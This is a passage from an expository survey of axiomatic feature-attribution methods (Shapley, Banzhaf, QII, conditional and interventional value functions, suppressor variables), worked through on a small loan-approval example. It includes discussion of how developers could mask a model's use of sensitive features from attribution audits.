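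In defense of completeness, Sundararajan and Najmi treat it as part of the problem, which is to divide the entire difference between two outputs among the features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign, since a score of 3 then stands for 3 units of the change in output.

This reply is convincing when there is a total to divide. If an insurer charges a driver $300 more than the standard premium and itemises the surcharge, the items have to add up to $300, even if the driver's age and car interact. The reply is weaker for a yes/no decision, which doesn't need to be divided into shares. In the exclusive-or case the total is zero, and dividing it correctly doesn't show that changing either feature alone could change the outcome.

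### Axioms from domain knowledge

Some researchers derive axioms from what experts in a field expect. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, do this for finance. One of their examples is a credit model that counts payments less than three months late and payments more than three months late. Longer delinquencies usually indicate greater risk, so each additional one should weigh more, and explanations should reflect this. Their axiom of pairwise monotonicity states that if

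$$f(x_i,x'_j,z)\geq f(x'_i,x_j,z)\ \text{ for all values } z \text{ of the other features}$$

then $A_i(x,x',f)\geq A_j(x,x',f)$. Baseline Shapley satisfies it. The difference between two features' Shapley values is a weighted sum of the differences that arise when one joins a set in place of the other, and the condition makes each of these at least zero.

The axiom compares total effects, not effects per payment. Suppose each long delinquency adds 30 points to a risk score and each short one adds 10. If a person has one of each, the long delinquency's attribution score must be at least as high as the short one's, but if the person has one long and five short ones, the totals are 30 and 50, so the short ones get the higher attribution score. The axiom constrains the explanation, not the model. If a badly trained model gives more weight to short delinquencies, the attribution scores should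 show it, because scores that always favoured the long ones would hide the fault from an auditor.

Chen and Guo add an axiom for diminishing effects: if each further increase in a feature has less effect on the model's output, the feature's score should also grow by less. They illustrate it with FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. Relative to a neutral sentence, the word "stable" before "earnings" scores 0.57, and "strong" scores 0.95. Adding "stable" therefore raises the score more than replacing "stable" with "strong" does. These scores fit the axiom, but its condition has to hold for every wording of the rest of the sentence, which a few examples cannot establish.

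Such axioms can conflict with more abstract ones. For $x_1^2x_2$, the output stays at 0 when either feature alone moves from 0 to 1, so the condition for pairwise monotonicity holds in both directions and the two scores must be equal. Completeness then makes each score 1/2. But symmetric monotonicity, dummy and completeness together require scores of 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for $x_2$, so no score can satisfy all four axioms.

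## A score derived from counting label changes

Axioms can also lead back to the single-change test. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, wanted to measure how much each feature matters across a whole dataset when nobody knows how the classifier works. (Two of them later worked on the study that withheld gender from classifiers.) Their score for feature i is

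$$\chi_i=\sum_{x\in B}\ \sum_{b:\,x[i:=b]\in B}\bigl|f(x[i:=b])-f(x)\bigr|$$

where B is the dataset and f(x) is 0 or 1. For each record, one finds the other records that differ from it only in feature i and counts those with a different label. On the loan table, changing income alone changes the decision in six of the eight rows, so income scores 6. Savings and the guarantor score 2 each. Dividing by eight gives each feature's probability of being pivotal.

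The numbers are therefore familiar, but Datta and colleagues give a new argument for them. They prove that any score satisfying three axioms must be a multiple of this one. The score also goes beyond the dummy axiom: if the dataset contains every combination of values, only dummies score zero. In the exclusive-or example, where two entries trigger an inspection when they disagree, each entry scores 4, although both had a Shapley score of 0 when (1,1) was the instance and (0,0) the baseline.

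### Why additivity forces every score to zero

Datta and colleagues first tried the traditional axioms: dummy, symmetry and additivity, which is linearity for plain sums. Their symmetry axiom requires that scores stay the same when features are renamed or when a feature's values are relabelled. For example, if the bank's form recorded savings as 0 and no savings as 1, every feature should keep its score. This requirement is reasonable for a score that describes the whole dataset, because the bank still makes the same decisions about the same people.

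Together, however, these axioms allow only a score of zero for every feature. The simplest case has one feature with the values 0 and 1. One classifier accepts only the value 1, and another accepts only the value 0. Swapping the two values turns either classifier into the other, so the feature must have the same score s in both. The sum of the two classifiers is 1 for every input, so the feature is a dummy in that sum and scores 0. By additivity, s + s = 0, so s = 0, even though the feature alone decides the outcome in each classifier.

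The general proof works the same way. It starts with a single-point classifier, which accepts only one combination of values. Changing feature i through all its k values while the other features stay fixed gives k single-point classifiers, and feature i must have the same score in all of them. Their sum does not depend on feature i, so k times that score is 0. Every classifier is a sum of single-point classifiers, so by additivity all its scores are zero.

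The Shapley value can satisfy additivity without always being zero because it compares an instance with a baseline, so the two values of a feature have different roles. Changing the feature from 0 to 1 gives a score of 1 for the classifier that accepts only 1, and −1 for the classifier that accepts only 0. These scores correctly cancel in the sum. A score for the whole dataset does not depend on the direction of change.

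One solution is to score each value of a feature separately. Datta and colleagues show in an appendix that dummy, symmetry and linearity then lead to a score equal to the average output with the feature set to that value, minus the overall average output. In the loan example, having income scores 3/4 − 3/8 = 3/8, and lacking it scores 0 − 3/8 = −3/8. These scores add up to zero, which is why additivity gives the feature as a whole a score of zero.

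### The disjoint union axiom

To score whole features, Datta and colleagues replace additivity with an axiom about combining data. Write φᵢ(W, L) for the score of feature i on a dataset with accepted inputs W and rejected inputs L. The disjoint union axiom requires that

$$\phi_i(W,L)+\phi_i(W,L')=\phi_i(W,\,L\cup L')$$

whenever L and L′ have no inputs in common, and likewise when one splits the accepted inputs and keeps the rejected ones. Suppose an auditor keeps the three approved loan applications and splits the five denials into two batches. A feature's score with the first batch plus its score with the second must equal its score on the full table. If the first batch contains the two denied applicants who have savings but no income, income scores 4 with that batch and 2 with the other, which makes 6.

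Additivity sums the outputs of two classifiers on the same inputs, while disjoint union pools different inputs under one classifier. The one-feature example is therefore not a problem for disjoint union. When a classifier accepts both values, the axiom splits its inputs into two datasets that each contain one accepted input. The feature is a dummy in both, so its score is 0 + 0 = 0. This does not constrain the score for a classifier that accepts one value and rejects the other.

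The proof that only the count satisfies dummy, symmetry and disjoint union has three steps.

1. Sort the accepted and rejected inputs into groups that share the values of all features except i. By disjoint union, the score is a sum over all pairs of one accepted group and one rejected group.
2. Drop every pair whose groups differ in the other features. Within such a pair, no accepted input differs from a rejected one only in feature i, so i is a dummy there and scores 0.
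3. In each remaining pair, only feature i varies. Let w of its values lead to acceptance and l to rejection. Because relabelling the values changes nothing, the score depends only on w and l. Disjoint union lets us split off one value at a time, so the score is w × l times the score for one accepted and one rejected value. Symmetry between features makes that last number the same constant for all of them.

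For income in the loan table, the groups are as follows:

| Savings, guarantor | Income values approved (w) | Income values denied (l) | w × l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The products add up to 3. The count is twice this, since it includes each pair of records from both ends.

The product w × l can inflate the score of a feature that has more values than the others. Suppose the form splits steady income into full-time and part-time work, and no steady income into students and the unemployed, but the bank treats the two categories in each pair alike. Each of the first three rows now has w = 2 and l = 2, so income's count rises from 6 to 24, while the count for savings rises only from 2 to 4. The ratio between the two counts doubles from 3 to 6, although no decision has changed. The symmetry axiom does not prevent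 this because it only covers renaming values.

The same appendix derives a weighted version that avoids this. It is the probability that redrawing feature i changes the label of a randomly chosen record. If the four income categories are equally common, this probability is still 3/8 for income and 1/8 for savings.

### The link to voting power

The count generalises an index that John Banzhaf published in 1965 to measure power in weighted voting. In the index, a voter's power is proportional to the number of coalitions that lose without that voter and win with them. If we treat the loan rule as a vote, income turns three losing coalitions into winning ones, while savings and the guarantor each do this for one. The counts of 6, 2 and 2 are double these numbers because they also include the changes from winning to losing when a voter leaves.

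Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to such indices for explaining AI, give the modern form for any value function v:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Unlike the Shapley value, this Banzhaf value gives every set S the same weight. With Q as the baseline, P's features have Banzhaf values of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, compared with Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Banzhaf values add up to 5/4, but the outputs for P and Q differ by 1, so the Banzhaf values violate completeness. Huang and colleagues score features by how much they help to guarantee an outcome, and define versions of this score based on both values.

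The count and the Banzhaf value agree only if adding a feature never turns a 1 into a 0. Naudot and colleagues give an example with three features in which a set is worth 1 if it contains one or two features, and 0 if it contains none or all three. A program that flags a form whenever its three yes/no entries are not all the same follows this rule. Adding a feature to the empty set raises the value by 1, adding it to one other feature changes nothing, and adding it to the other two lowers the value by 1. All three Banzhaf values are therefore 0. The count is 4 for each feature because it sums absolute differences, which cannot cancel. This makes the count better for learning whether the program uses an entry at all. But the count does not show the direction of the effect, so an applicant could not tell from it whether a higher income helps or hurts.

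### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and accepts the input if the total reaches a threshold q. People often read the weights as measures of importance, and Datta and colleagues' score largely agrees with this reading if every feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1. They prove that a feature with a larger absolute weight then never scores lower than one with a smaller absolute weight. They also state the converse, but it fails if the threshold is so high that the classifier rejects every input, because all scores are then zero whatever the weights. The common range matters because the weight for an income in dollars is a thousand times smaller than the weight for the same income in thousands of dollars.

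The agreement holds within one classifier but not between classifiers. Suppose the only feature is x, and the classifier accepts if wx ≥ q. It rejects a share q/w of all inputs and accepts the rest, so the probability that two independently drawn values get different labels is

$$\chi=2\cdot\frac{q}{w}\Bigl(1-\frac{q}{w}\Bigr)$$

The score is highest when w = 2q, where half of all inputs pass. (The paper once prints this condition as q = 2w.) With a threshold of 1, a weight of 2 gives a score of 0.5, a weight of 4 gives 0.375, and a weight of 10 gives 0.18. As the weight rises above 2, the classifier accepts more values of x, so fewer changes to x alter the label.

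Whether this is a fault depends on the question the score is used to answer. The lower score correctly reflects that changes to x now alter the label less often. But an auditor who sees a feature's score fall between two versions of a model cannot conclude that the developers reduced the feature's weight.

### The study of Google's ads

Datta and colleagues tried the score on Google's advertising system, which they could observe only from outside. They used three features from Google's ad settings page: gender (male or female), age (18–24, 35–44 or 55–64) and language (English or Spanish). In each of 100 rounds, software opened 12 fresh browsers, gave each a random profile and reloaded the BBC's news page ten times. These 1,200 simulated users received 32,451 ads, 763 of them distinct. The researchers kept the 55 distinct ads that each appeared more than 100 times.

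Each profile then had a list of 55 frequencies instead of a yes/no label. The researchers replaced the difference in labels with a distance between lists, defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. This distance is 0 if two profiles received the ads in the same proportions and 1 if they had no ad in common. The influence was 0.124 for gender, 0.120 for age and 0.141 for language, and they concluded that no feature had a strong influence overall.

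They had also derived the distance version from axioms, but their proof assumes that the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Cosine distance breaks this rule. If one profile receives only ad A, another only ad B, and a third both equally often, the first two are at distance 1 from each other, but each is only 0.29 from the third. The score can still be calculated with cosine distance, but the theorem as stated does not justify it.

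Scores for single ads were more revealing. Language scored 0.167 for an ad in Spanish, which Google had served only to browsers set to Spanish. Datta and colleagues report that the next highest score for any ad and feature was 0.075. Language cannot score higher than 0.167 if a profile's value is its share of the ad's appearances and the total is divided by the 12 profiles. The shares add up to 1 and the formula counts each difference twice, so the maximum is 2/12, or 0.167.

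Low scores in this study are harder to interpret. Averaged over the 55 ads, gender and age each scored 0.032 and language scored 0.033. Even if Google had ignored the settings, an ad that appeared 100 times would have been spread unevenly over the profiles by chance, giving it a gender score of about 0.03. Because the score uses absolute differences, this noise adds up instead of cancelling. Ads that appeared more often would have had less noise, but the averages are still weak evidence that the settings mattered.

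Datta and colleagues call their results "illustrative rather than informative", since it is no surprise that Google shows Spanish ads to Spanish speakers. They counted the ads shown and could not measure whether real people would have clicked on them. They note that the exact score is hard to compute for many features, though random samples give good estimates. They also note that other datasets may not contain the pairs of records needed to compute the score, whereas here they could create all 12 profiles themselves.

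### Scores from the data alone

Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, found that no two of 12,156 photographs of happy and sad faces differed in only one pixel, so the count was zero for every pixel. Their own scores compare an instance with all the other records, however many features differ, and never query the classifier. They require six properties:

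- Adding the same amounts to every record leaves the scores unchanged.
- Rotating or reflecting the data rotates or reflects the scores in the same way.
- The scores vary continuously with the data.
- Swapping the two labels leaves the scores unchanged.
- A new record with a higher value of feature i cannot lower the feature's score if it has the instance's label, and cannot raise the score if it has the other label (monotonicity).
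- If coin flips decide the labels of all the other records, every feature's expected score is zero (non-bias).

The argument for monotonicity uses the example of a person who blames a rejected loan on old age. Finding other older people who were rejected should strengthen this claim, and finding some who got the loan should weaken it. The rotation property is harder to defend for a loan form, because it treats a mixture of income and age as a feature like any other.

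Exactly one family of scores has all six properties:

$$\phi(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}(y-x)\,\alpha(\lVert y-x\rVert)\,s(x,y)$$

Here s(x, y) is 1 if the two records have the same label and −1 otherwise, and α is any non-negative function of the distance between them. Sliwinski and colleagues call these scores monotone influence measures. A positive score means higher values of the feature are associated with the instance's label.

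If α is always 1, P's income scores 4, and savings and the guarantor score 2 each. For Q, income scores −2 and the others 0. The scores violate the dummy axiom, which is not among the six, even though these results look reasonable. Suppose the form also includes favourite colour, which has two possible values and which the bank ignores, and all 16 combinations occur once. Of the eight records whose colour differs from Q's, five are denials, like Q's, and three are approvals. Colour therefore scores 2 or −2 for Q, depending on how the form codes it, while savings still score 0.

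The choice of α can also reverse the sign of a score. For the face photographs, Sliwinski and colleagues used α(d) = 1/d², which gives nearby records more weight. On the original loan table, this choice gives Q's income a score of −1/3 and Q's savings a score of 2/3. The positive score suggests that having savings makes a denial more likely, although savings never hurt an applicant under the loan rule. The score is positive because the record with savings that is most similar to Q's is also a denial.

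The scores for one happy face highlighted a bright mouth with dark corners, and altering the photograph in the direction of the scores seemed to widen the smile. The result for a tilted face, which few other photographs resembled, was meaningless. The researchers suggest querying the classifier first to obtain more records near the instance. This helps when data is sparse, but it would not fix the problem with favourite colour, because the loan table is already complete.

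A second experiment used 398,684 arrest records from Chicago, where a police algorithm rates each person's risk of involvement in a shooting from 0 to 500. The algorithm uses eight attributes, none of which is race. For a person rated 346, race scored 38.55, a larger effect than seven of the eight attributes had. Sliwinski and colleagues attribute such scores to correlations between race and the attributes the algorithm uses, and they warn that only access to the algorithm can show whether race is an input.

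Correlation may be only part of the explanation. For this dataset, the paper coded race as 1 for people of the same race as the person being scored and 0 for everyone else, and it replaced s(x, y) with the difference between the two ratings. Anyone whose rating is well above those of comparable people of other races then gets a positive score for race, even if race is unrelated to the ratings.

They also prove that summing one version of their scores over every input that lacks a feature gives a fixed multiple of the feature's Banzhaf value. The spurious scores for a dummy feature therefore cancel in the total, but this doesn't help a person who receives only one of them.

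### Scores for sets of features

A separate score for each feature cannot show that P's savings and guarantor are substitutes. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, score sets of features as well. They start from the model's output when the features in a set have the instance's values and the rest have baseline values. For two features i and j, their score is the average, over all sets T of other features, of

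$$v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

This is the joint effect of adding both features, minus their separate effects. Larger sets have a similar formula with alternating signs, and for a single feature the score is the Banzhaf value. The general form is the Banzhaf interaction index. For P, with Q as the baseline, it gives:

| Set | Score |
|---|---|
| Income | 3/4 |
| Savings; guarantor | 1/4 each |
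| Income and savings; income and guarantor | 1/2 each |
| Savings and guarantor | −1/2 |
| All three | −1 |

Income works together with either of the other features, so those pairs score above zero. Savings and the guarantor can replace each other, so their score is negative. Income secures the loan when combined with either savings or a guarantor, and the score of −1 for all three features corrects for counting that loan twice.

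Patel and colleagues prove that only this index satisfies four axioms. Under symmetry, renaming features does not change their scores. The limit condition fixes the score of the full feature set, which is −1 for P. Monotonicity requires a set's score to rise if its joint effect grows in some situation and shrinks in none. Generalised 2-efficiency requires that when two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores, both alone and in combination with other features. An earlier characterisation also used linearity, the dummy axiom and a recursive property, all of which monotonicity makes unnecessary.

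The merging axiom replaces completeness, and the Shapley value violates it. If savings and the guarantor become one feature that is either present or absent as a whole, the loan requires income and this merged feature. Income and the merged feature then each have a Banzhaf value of 1/2, which equals the sum of the separate values for savings and the guarantor, 1/4 + 1/4. The merged feature's Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values add up to only 1/3. Patel and colleagues consider the axiom important for text, since one program may treat "isn't" as a single word and another may split it in two. The axiom still allows the remaining features' scores to change, and income's Banzhaf value falls from 3/4 to 1/2 after the merger.

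In one experiment, the language model BERT correctly rated a film review as positive because the review ended by calling the film "not a bad movie". LIME, a popular method that scores words separately, gave "not" a high score of 2.74 and "bad" a score of −0.71. The Banzhaf index gave both words weak scores and their combination a strong positive one, which better reflects how the two words express praise together.

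Another experiment tested monotonicity on a small decision tree that predicts high incomes from census data. The researchers lowered the tree's output for married, well-educated people with low capital gains from 0.67 to 0.01, so that being married now raised the output for well-educated people only in combination with high capital gains. For one married woman, the index for marriage and capital gains as a pair rose from 0.56 to 0.88. A rival measure, the change in output when both features are reset at once, stayed at 0.72.

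The index also has a geometric meaning. In the polynomial of degree k that best fits a model with yes/no inputs, measured by squared error, the coefficients of the terms with k features are the scores for sets of k features. For the loan rule, the best linear approximation has coefficients 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Scoring sets as well as single features makes the explanation much longer, since a model with 30 features has 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

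## Correlated features and the meaning of "held fixed"

In the loan table, all eight combinations of feature values are equally common, so learning that an applicant has savings does not change the chance that they have a steady income. In real data it usually would, and a Shapley score then depends on how one fills in the features outside a set S while holding those in S fixed.

The conditional value function, with which Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP, fills them in from people who match the instance on S.

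The interventional value function draws them from the whole population, whatever the fixed values are:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S,\,X_{N\setminus S})\,]$$

The features outside S keep their correlations with one another under the interventional version, but lose their correlations with S.

Janzing and colleagues compare the two on a small example. A model has two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second is always a copy of the first. The model uses only the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The instance is (1, 1).

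| Features known | Conditional worth | Interventional worth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| original | 1 | 1 |
| copy | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional version, whichever feature becomes known first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/4. Under the interventional version, the original adds 1/2 in either position and the copy never adds anything, so the original scores 1/2 and the copy scores 0.

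The copy is a dummy feature, so the conditional scores break the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the other seven got non-zero conditional scores. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem. As Janzing and colleagues explain, Shapley's axioms apply to the value function, and knowing the copy raises the conditional worth.

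Conditional scores are linear as long as the list of features stays the same. Sundararajan and Najmi also report a violation of linearity, but they scored each separate model only on the feature it uses. In their example, feature y scores 22.5 for the model y² and 0 for the model x, but 13.25 for the sum of the two models. With both features listed for both models, y scores 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25.

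A more practical difficulty is that exact matches are rare. If no other record shares any of a record's values, as can happen with incomes in exact dollars, knowing any one feature identifies the record, and all features get the same conditional score. Analysts can treat nearby values as matches, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as matches.

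### The causal argument for independent draws

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model. Seeing that an applicant has savings makes a steady income more likely, which raises the expected output even if the model ignores savings. Typing "savings" into the form does not change the income entry. In causal inference, E[Y | X = x] is the expected output after seeing x, and E[Y | do(X = x)] is the expected output after setting x. Inside the program, one input does not affect another, so setting the inputs in S leaves the rest with their usual joint distribution, which gives the interventional formula.

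The single-change test also sets feature values. At (1, 1), changing the original alone alters the output, but changing the copy alone does not. The results of COUNTER, the redrawing score, depend on where the new values are drawn from. If the original's new value comes from records that match on the copy, that value is always 1, and both features score 0. If it comes from the whole population, the original scores 1/2 and the copy scores 0.

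Lundberg and Lee's software approximated the conditional expectations by drawing features independently. Janzing and colleagues think this approximation was right and warn others not to "improve" it. They also compared conditional and interventional scores on linear models, and the conditional scores had larger errors. But they defined the true score as a feature's weight times its distance from its average, which is the interventional score for a linear model, so the comparison was almost certain to favor the interventional scores.

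*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which lets a change in one feature affect others as it would in the world. In the copy example, it gives each feature 1/4 if the copy causes the original, but gives the original 1/2 and the copy 0 if the original causes the copy. The analyst therefore has to know the causal relations between features.

### Inputs that never occur

Changing the original alone produces the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. We know what f = x₁ does there, but nobody has trained or tested a real model on such inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If we remove pixels by blacking them out, this quirk can strongly affect the scores for a photograph of a dog.

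In the copy example, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make the same prediction for everyone. The interventional scores for x₁ and x₂ are 1/2 and 0 under the first model and 0 and 1/2 under the second, while the conditional scores are 1/4 and 1/4 under both. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show how a developer could exploit this. They trained a neural network to predict high incomes from census data, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5 percent of the data, but its interventional score for sex was zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a worse case from earlier research, in which models used only a sensitive feature such as race to decide on realistic inputs, but their behaviour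 on unrealistic inputs had been changed so that the scores did not show this.

Interventional scores can also mislead even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 records with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In one percent of the records, the first five features followed the opposite value. A detector identified all these outliers correctly, so a good explanation should give the five deviating features the highest scores. The interventional scores did not do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional scores failed far less often. The interventional calculation kept creating new outliers like the ones it was supposed to explain, because it spliced records of zeros together with records of ones.

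Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, trace the problem to training. If older applicants nearly always have higher incomes, a classifier that uses only age and one that uses only income can fit the data equally well. They prove a general version, in which a feature's influence is the probability that redrawing it changes the label. Suppose a region of inputs contains at most a share ε of the data, but redrawing one feature moves a record from outside the region into it with probability γ. Then for any classifier, there is another that disagrees with it on at most a share ε of the data and in which the feature's influence is at least γ/2. There is also one in which the influence is at most 1 − γ/2. In the copy example, ε is 0 and γ is 1/2, so some classifier gives every real input the same label as f = x₁, but the copy's influence in it is at least 1/4.

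Their remedy is to have an expert pick a feature whose influence looks suspicious, label some artificial records in which only that feature has changed, and retrain the classifier. They prove that if two classifiers disagree on at most ε₁ of the data and ε₂ of the altered records, the feature's influence in the two differs by at most ε₁ + ε₂. An expert can probably say how a bank should treat a young applicant with a high income, but nobody can say what the right label is for a person whose height is recorded as 180 centimetres in one field and 60 inches in another.

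The age-only and income-only classifiers do classify a young high earner differently. The interventional score describes the program accurately, but it gives unrealistic inputs a weight that few users would choose. Sarpong and Commey describe a compromise that draws features independently but keeps only realistic combinations. In the copy example, fixing the copy at 1 then leaves only inputs whose original is also 1, so both scores return to 1/4 and the dummy feature gets credit again.

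### Telling use from correlation

Quantitative Input Influence (QII), a framework that Datta and colleagues published in 2016, deliberately breaks correlations between inputs. Their example is a moving company that uses a classifier to hire staff. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated inputs, and the classifier accepts 20 percent of the women. Replacing each woman's gender with a random value leaves the number accepted unchanged, while randomising lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20 percent. The classifier is therefore using lifting ability, which the company may be able to defend in court as a business necessity, rather than gender.

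In general, QII measures the effect of redrawing feature i on any chosen statistic Q, such as the share of women hired:

$$\iota_Q(i)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

U is a second random record, so $X_{-i}U_i$ is one person's record with feature i taken from another's. To measure the influence of a set of features, QII takes all of them from the same second record, which preserves the correlations within the set. Datta and colleagues define QII this way, although Sundararajan and Najmi describe it as drawing every feature separately. Averaging a feature's marginal influence over the orders in which features join the redrawn set gives its Shapley value. For a single decision, this value equals the interventional Shapley score.

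Datta and colleagues tested QII by building discrimination into a classifier. They randomly assigned zip codes to people in census data and made the classifier reject everyone in a protected group who had certain zip codes. As they increased the share of these zip codes, the influence of gender rose almost in proportion. They also examined a separate model that predicted arrests. It flagged a man who had no history of drug use or smoking. Race, age and gender had the most influence on his result, so the model was using race directly.

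A QII of zero for gender rules out only direct use; the company could still use a proxy, like the zip codes that carried information about ethnicity. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out that this approach requires the protected attribute to be an input. A conditional score for gender would still be non-zero if the moving company replaced gender with a perfect substitute, but it would also be non-zero for a company that considers only lifting ability.

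### Explaining a model or explaining the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither value function is right in general. A bank's customer wants to know about the bank's model, while a biologist may care about a model only as a way to learn about a disease.

For the bank, they trained a model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set the top ones to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was guaranteed because, in such a model, the interventional score is exactly the change in log odds from setting a feature to its average. Still, the result confirms that the score measures what this customer wants to know about the model.

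For the biologist's case, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a type of linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores found more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores. If the lasso picks the wrong gene from a group, the right gene's interventional score is zero, whereas conditional scoring divides the credit among the correlated genes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the dummy axiom is not always useful. Interventional scores also recovered more of the true genes when the model was an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes.

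Frye and colleagues explain that conditional scores describe the data when a model's predicted probabilities are correct, because the conditional worth of a set of features is then the actual probability of the label given those features. They checked this with a model that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. The conditional scores closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature, which they measured by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets.

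The scale of the output also matters. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proves that Shapley scores match the evidence in the data if the model is correct, the missing features follow their conditional distribution, and the averaging uses probabilities. Credit models often use log odds instead. Suppose the known features leave two equally likely cases, with log odds of 0 and 4. Averaging the log odds gives 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88 percent, but averaging the two probabilities gives 74 percent.

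### Features that only remove noise

A feature can improve a prediction without being related to the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is linked to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can make better predictions by correcting blood pressure for age. Age is then called a suppressor variable. Age alone carries no information about the disease, but it helps the model remove noise from blood pressure.

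Suppose the disease and old age each add 1 to a patient's pressure reading. Half the patients are old and half are ill, independently of each other. Subtracting age from pressure then identifies every ill patient.

| Patient | Pressure (x₁) | Age (x₂) | Output (x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old, healthy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Young, ill | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Old, ill | 2 | 1 | 1 |

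Half of each age group is ill, so age alone doesn't help predict the disease. But changing the young, ill patient's age from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0, so age passes the single-change test. The interventional scores for this patient are 1/2 for age and 0 for pressure, because a pressure of 1 is average. The conditional scores are 1/4 each, because knowing either feature alone leaves the chance of illness at 1/2, and learning the other raises it to 1.

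Haufe and colleagues consider such attributions incorrect for most purposes people have in mind. They propose the statistical association property, which allows a feature to have a non-zero score only if it is associated with the true outcome by itself. They list LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP among the methods that violate it, though they note that the result for Shapley values may depend on the value function. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for many popular methods in a problem with two features and correlated noise. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

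The effect can be large. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the best linear model gives the suppressor a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative feature, where c is the correlation of the noise in the two features and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem for many methods in simulations, but acknowledges that its extent in real applications is hard to estimate.

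One can reply that the scores describe the model faithfully, the standard Chen and colleagues apply to the bank. The disease model does subtract age, and without the age entry its best possible accuracy would fall from 100 to 75 percent. Haufe and colleagues answer that this faithfulness is not enough. The model's output is statistically unrelated to age, and when a patient gets older, pressure rises too and the output stays the same. Editing the age field changes the output only because the pressure field stays the same.

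Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ in what stays fixed. A doctor who took the score of 1/2 to mean that youth is a risk factor would be wrong. So would an engineer who deleted the age field because age has nothing to do with the disease. The ambiguity is more serious for a protected attribute. A hiring model with a non-zero score for gender may be penalising women, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of gender from another input, and the score alone does not distinguish these cases.

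The statistical association property also has a drawback, because it excludes features that are informative only in combination. In the program that flags a form when two yes/no entries disagree, if both entries are random and independent, neither alone is associated with the output. Both must therefore score zero, although together they determine the output completely. Haufe and colleagues accept that different purposes need different definitions of a correct explanation, and want researchers to state the purpose before designing the method.

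### Axioms for learning from data

Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, look for axioms that suit a scientist who wants to learn about a disease. They object to Shapley values because a feature loses credit when the data contain copies of it. They use the loan rule as their example. If a set's worth is the information it gives about the decision, measured in bits, income scores 0.65, and savings and the guarantor score 0.15 each. With three extra copies of income in the data, income and its copies score 0.15 each, and the other two features score 0.18 each. A scientist who suspected a mechanism and therefore measured several proteins from it would see the mechanism's importance shrink.

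Let ν(S) be the predictive worth of a set, which never falls when a feature joins. Catav and colleagues require three properties:

- A feature's score is at least what it adds to all the other features together (marginal contribution).
- Removing other features from the data never raises a feature's score (elimination).
- The scores are the smallest that satisfy the other two properties (minimalism).

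Only one score meets all three requirements:

$$I(i)=\max_{S}\,\bigl[\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\bigr]$$

To see why, suppose we keep only feature i and the features in some set S. Feature i must then score at least what it adds to S. By the elimination axiom, its score in the full data is at least as high. This holds for every S, so the score is at least the most that i adds to any S, and minimalism rules out anything higher.

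Under the loan rule, income scores 0.75 bits and the other features score 0.25 each, no matter how many copies of income there are. The scores total 1.25 bits, more than the 0.95 bits that all the features provide together, so completeness fails.

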